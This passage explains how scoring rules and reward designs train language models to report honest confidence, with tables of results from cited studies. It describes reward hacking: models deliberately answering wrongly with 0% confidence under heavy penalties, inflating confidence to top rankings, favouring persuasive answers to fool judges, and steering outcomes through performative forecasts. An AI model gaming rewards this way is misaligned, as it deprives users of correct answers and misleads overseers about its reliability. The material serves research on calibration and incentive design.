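Multiplying this out gives p − 2pq + q², which is the same as

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

If an AI system is penalised by the Brier score, its expected loss is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where p is the probability that its answer is correct and q is the probability it reports. The report affects only the second term, which is zero only when q = p. With p = 0.7, an honest report loses 0.21 on average, and a report of 90% loses 0.25.

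Some penalties reward exaggeration even though they look just as reasonable. The table shows the average loss under three scoring rules for an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

| Report | Plain gap | Squared gap (Brier) | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.30 | 0.29 | 1.39 |

The plain gap keeps falling as the report rises to 100%, so it rewards overconfidence about any answer that is more likely right than wrong. The Brier and logarithmic rules are proper scoring rules, and their loss is lowest at 70%. The logarithmic rule uses the same penalty as pretraining, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It penalizes near-certain wrong answers much more than the Brier rule does. A wrong answer at 99.99% confidence has a logarithmic loss of 9.2, while the Brier loss cannot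 exceed 1.

### Rewarding the answer and the report together

A weather forecaster cannot change the weather, but a model chooses the answer whose chance of being right it then reports. If only the Brier score counted, it could give a deliberately wrong answer, report 0% confidence and lose nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore gave a model 1 point for a correct answer and subtracted the Brier loss. The expected reward is then

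p − [p(1 − p) + (q − p)²] = p² − (q − p)²

A model's highest expected reward for an answer is p², which it gets by reporting q = p. Since p² is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, the model does best by giving its most likely answer and reporting the true chance that it is right. The next table shows this for a question where answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 30% chance.

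| Answer | Report | Brier score only | Correctness minus Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| A | 90% | −0.33 | 0.27 |
| B | 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0% | 0 | 0 |

This reward is closely related to the tests that Kalai and colleagues proposed, in which a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and answering is worthwhile only above a confidence of t. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that combining such tests over many thresholds encourages honest percentages. For example, an examiner could draw t at random, keep it secret, and count an answer only if the reported confidence q is above t. A model that overstates its confidence will sometimes have an answer counted when the penalty is too high for its actual confidence, and one that understates it will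 miss tests worth taking. If the examiner draws t with probability density 2(1 − t), a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² on average and a wrong one loses q², which is the reward that Damani and colleagues used.

### Results of calibration training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the information it needed. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence level. They then tested it on the original questions, with both paragraphs present, and on six unfamiliar sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

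| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Accuracy on unfamiliar sets | Calibration error on unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Same, with a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 7 | 53.9% | 24 |
| Half a point for "I don't know" | 62.1% | 31 | 54.0% | 35 |
| Correctness minus Brier loss | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

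The new reward almost eliminated calibration error on the familiar kind of question and lowered accuracy by less than a point. It also did slightly better than training a second model to judge the first model's answers, an approach that requires running two models. Giving half a point for "I don't know" helped less because it teaches a model only whether its confidence is above or below 50%. In a separate run on 15,000 mathematics problems, the new reward reduced calibration error from 26 points to 10 and left accuracy almost unchanged.

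The new reward reduced the error more than the written analysis did. Asking the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error from 37 points to 34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 9 points even without the analysis.

The benefit varied between models. The same training reduced calibration error on the familiar questions from 38 points to 9 in OLMo-2-7B, but only from 36 to 23 in Qwen3-8B. On unfamiliar questions, all three models still had errors of 17 to 21 points, compared with 13 for the overconfident speaker in the opening example of calibration.

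### When a model gains by answering wrongly

The reward for a correct answer must be large enough relative to the calibration penalty. If designers double the Brier loss, the best expected reward for an answer with probability p of being correct is p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1). This is negative when p is below 50%, so the model does better on such questions by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting 0%, which earns zero. With the logarithmic penalty at full weight, the same happens when p is below about 65%.

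Tan and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model. The table gives its accuracy on one set of questions, grouped by difficulty.

| Difficulty | Correctness only | Minus Brier loss | Minus twice the Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 63% | 63% | 53% |
| Medium | 43% | 42% | 23% |
| Hard | 21% | 20% | 10% |

Doubling the penalty caused the largest relative drop in accuracy on the hard questions, as the calculation predicts. On a set of advanced mathematics problems, accuracy fell to almost zero. The model sometimes replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence. With the Brier score alone and no reward for correctness, accuracy was close to zero on every set.

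Models do not always fail when they have an incentive to. The doubled penalty hardly affected accuracy on another set of mathematics problems, including hard ones that the model solved only about a third of the time. Damani and colleagues likewise found that the logarithmic penalty reduced accuracy only to 59.5% on their main task. But when they asked the same model to predict random draws from five options, it gave up on nearly every question. They suspect that the outcome depends on the questions and the size of the model, and neither team can yet predict when the incentive will lead to failure.

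Tan and colleagues also compared several rewards under which honesty and effort are always best. Some penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, and others do the reverse. In theory all of them lead to perfect calibration, but training stops short of that, and models tended to end up with more of whichever error the reward penalised less. Designers who fear overconfidence more than underconfidence can therefore choose a reward that penalises overconfidence more.

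### Rewarding the report separately

Another way to stop a model from sacrificing its answers is to apply the confidence reward only to its confidence reports. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had a model answer first, treated the answer as fixed, and then trained only the confidence report with the logarithmic rule. The model therefore could not improve its score by choosing a worse answer, even though the rule penalizes confident errors harshly.

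After training, the model's calibration error on trivia questions fell from 34.6 points to 2.3, while its accuracy stayed at 63%. Its calibration error on medical exam questions, which it had not trained on, fell from 44.8 points to 11.5. On a test of common sense, the error stayed at about 29 points. The model's confidence reports on that test may still have become more informative, because the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one rose from 54% to 64%.

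This method makes the reports more accurate but does not improve the answers. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* describes a way to train both at once, with one reward for the reasoning and answer and another for the confidence report. The argument for separate rewards is that changes that make an overconfident model more accurate also tend to raise its confidence, while the calibration penalty lowers it, so under a single reward the two adjustments partly cancel. This is compatible with the proof by Damani and colleagues, which concerns which policy earns the most reward, not how easily training finds it.

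Across five mathematics tests, the separate rewards gave an average accuracy of 60.8% and an average calibration error of 12.8 points, compared with 56.5% and 13.9 points for the combined reward of Damani and colleagues on the same model. Separation therefore mainly protected accuracy. Damani and colleagues had also tried a version of separation, which gave a calibration error of 8 points, compared with 3 for their combined reward, but they started it from a model that had already had ordinary reward training.

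The separate confidence reward is flawed in theory because it uses the absolute difference between the report and a target. The target combines whether this answer was right with the share of the model's attempts at the same question that were right. Suppose the two have equal weight and 70% of a large number of attempts are right. The target is then 85% for a right answer and 35% for a wrong one, so reporting 85% gives the smallest average difference, although the calibrated report would be 70%. Tan and colleagues note that the method is not a proper scoring rule. Its good results suggest that steadier feedback from several attempts can make up for an imperfect rule, at least on these tests.

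The more recent *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier score but also uses confidence levels that the model states while it is still working on the problem.

### When only the best score wins

All these rewards depend on a model's own score. Honesty can stop being the best policy if only the highest scorer gets a prize. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, a rival reports 70%, and a coin flip breaks ties. A model that also reports 70% wins half the time, but a model that reports 71% wins whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time.

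| Report | Average Brier loss | Chance of winning the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 0.2101 | 30% |
| 70% | 0.2100 | 50% |
| 71% | 0.2101 | 70% |
| 90% | 0.2500 | 70% |

A report of 71% beats the rival whenever the event happens. It raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points and makes the forecast worse by only 0.0001. If the rival expects this and reports 72%, a report of 73% wins 70% of the time, and so on until both report 100%. Neither can then gain by being more honest, since a lower report would win only when the event didn't happen.

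Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, studied forecasters who care about both their score and their rank, and found that they typically exaggerate towards 0 or 100%. Well-calibrated forecasters can therefore look overconfident, though someone who understands the exaggeration can correct for it. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) also finds consistent exaggeration in larger contests, but it identifies conditions under which forecasts stay close to the forecasters' true beliefs.

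Real competitors do plan this way. Witkowski and colleagues cite the winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results, who modelled his competitors' likely submissions and then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

Their remedy is a lottery. They prove that no contest can always make honesty strictly best if it picks the winner without any randomness. In their lottery for a single event, each of n forecasters wins with probability

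1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

where the score is 1 minus the Brier loss. A forecaster cannot change the others' scores, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score. In the example above, an honest report gives her a 50% chance against the rival and a report of 90% lowers it to 48%.

Luck largely decides a single lottery. When there are many events, the organisers can hold one lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If one forecaster always reports the true probability of 70% and the other always reports 90%, the first has a 52% chance of winning each lottery and, over 1,000 independent events, about a 90% chance of winning the prize. Honest reporting remains her best policy provided she believes the events' outcomes are independent of one another.

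AI systems face a similar contest when companies compete for first place in published rankings. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) consider a test whose questions all depend on the same election. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the election is evenly balanced and settles every question. An honest model reports 50% throughout and loses 0.25 per question. If two other models assign 100% to opposite results, one of them will score perfectly and top the ranking, although each model's expected loss is 0.5 per question. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models do this. They recommend testing over several separate periods, because a model guessing four unrelated elections has only a 1 in 16 chance of getting them all right.

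Reward training can compare attempts without creating such a contest. The algorithm that Damani and colleagues used takes each attempt's reward and subtracts the average reward for the model's attempts at the same question. As in the lottery, honesty remains the best policy because no attempt needs to earn the highest reward.

### Missing outcomes and mistaken judges

A scoring rule can't score a question without a known outcome, such as whether a client would have done better to settle a lawsuit. These questions add nothing to the reward, so a model's honesty about them depends on habits it learned elsewhere. The questions that do get answers may also be unrepresentative. For example, a dataset might contain 100 questions about whether various events will happen before 2036. If five of the events have already happened, those five questions have the answer "yes" and the other 95 remain open.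 A model trained only on the resolved questions gets the highest reward by reporting 100%. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset had resolved early in this way.

Grading errors also change the best report. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% for an automatic system that settles forecasting questions. If a grader marks 5% of answers wrongly at random, an answer with a 99% chance of being right has only a 94% chance of being marked right, so the best report is 94%. Random errors therefore make a model too cautious about answers that are almost certainly right.

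A judge who can be persuaded creates the opposite problem. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and the judge accepts all of those and half of the wrong ones. The judge then marks 80% of the answers right, so under the reward of Damani and colleagues, the best confidence report is 80%. The highest expected reward also rises from 0.36 with an accurate judge to 0.64, so training favours persuasive answers as well as inflated reports. A proper scoring rule cannot correct this because it rewards accurate forecasts of the verdict, even when the verdict is wrong. Damani and colleagues avoided the problem in training by using questions whose answers a program could check. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest extending their own method to language-model judges and to reward models trained on human preferences. The problem would matter there, especially if those judges favour confident answers,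 as the reward models tested by Leng and colleagues did.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

The proof that honesty is best also assumes that the forecast does not influence the event, which can fail when people act on the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 article by McCarthy.

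Suppose a trusted AI system publishes its estimate of the chance that a bank will fail, and alarming forecasts lead customers to withdraw their money. If the system reports a probability of q, the true chance of failure becomes 0.2 + 0.6q.

| Report | True chance after the report | Average Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

Only a report of 50% turns out to be accurate, and it scores worst of the three. The extreme reports score better because they make the outcome easier to predict. The system can earn the same score by calming the customers or causing a panic, so the rule gives it no reason to prefer the harmless option.

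Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that when a forecast can influence the outcome, the report that scores best generally differs from what the forecaster believes after making it. For a question with two possible outcomes, designers can choose a rule that brings the best report as close to accuracy as they like, provided that the forecast's influence is limited. No scoring rule can guarantee this with more than two outcomes. Chan (2022) finds in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating events, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits.

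A model that answers wrongly on purpose and reports 0% confidence does the same thing on a small scale, because it guarantees its own failure in order to predict it perfectly. The reward for correctness solves that case because the designers know which outcome they want. An AI agent that estimates whether its own project will succeed has similar control over the result, so it would need a large enough reward for success. The designers cannot use this remedy for election forecasts, because they should not favour either result.

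### Errors that an average hides

A model can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated on the questions a particular user asks. Suppose it reports 80% confidence on 100 legal questions and 100 medical ones, and gets 95 of the legal questions and 65 of the medical ones right. Its measured calibration error is zero because 160 of its 200 answers, or 80%, are right. But a doctor who relies on it will see 35 errors in 100 answers when she expects 20.

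The Brier score gives the model a reason to tell the subjects apart, because reporting 95% on law and 65% on medicine would lower its average loss from 0.16 to about 0.14. Calibration error alone gives no such reason, and can even be lower for the less useful forecast. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal a 1% chance and is perfectly calibrated. A second gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others. The second forecaster's calibration error is about 1 percentage point, but her average Brier loss is 0.0085, compared with 0.0099 for the first.

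A scoring rule can teach a model to distinguish subjects only if they appear in its training. When the model that Damani and colleagues trained answered the same question several times and gave different answers, at most one could be right, so its confidence in them should have added up to no more than 100%. The total stayed close to 100% on familiar kinds of questions but often exceeded it on unfamiliar ones.
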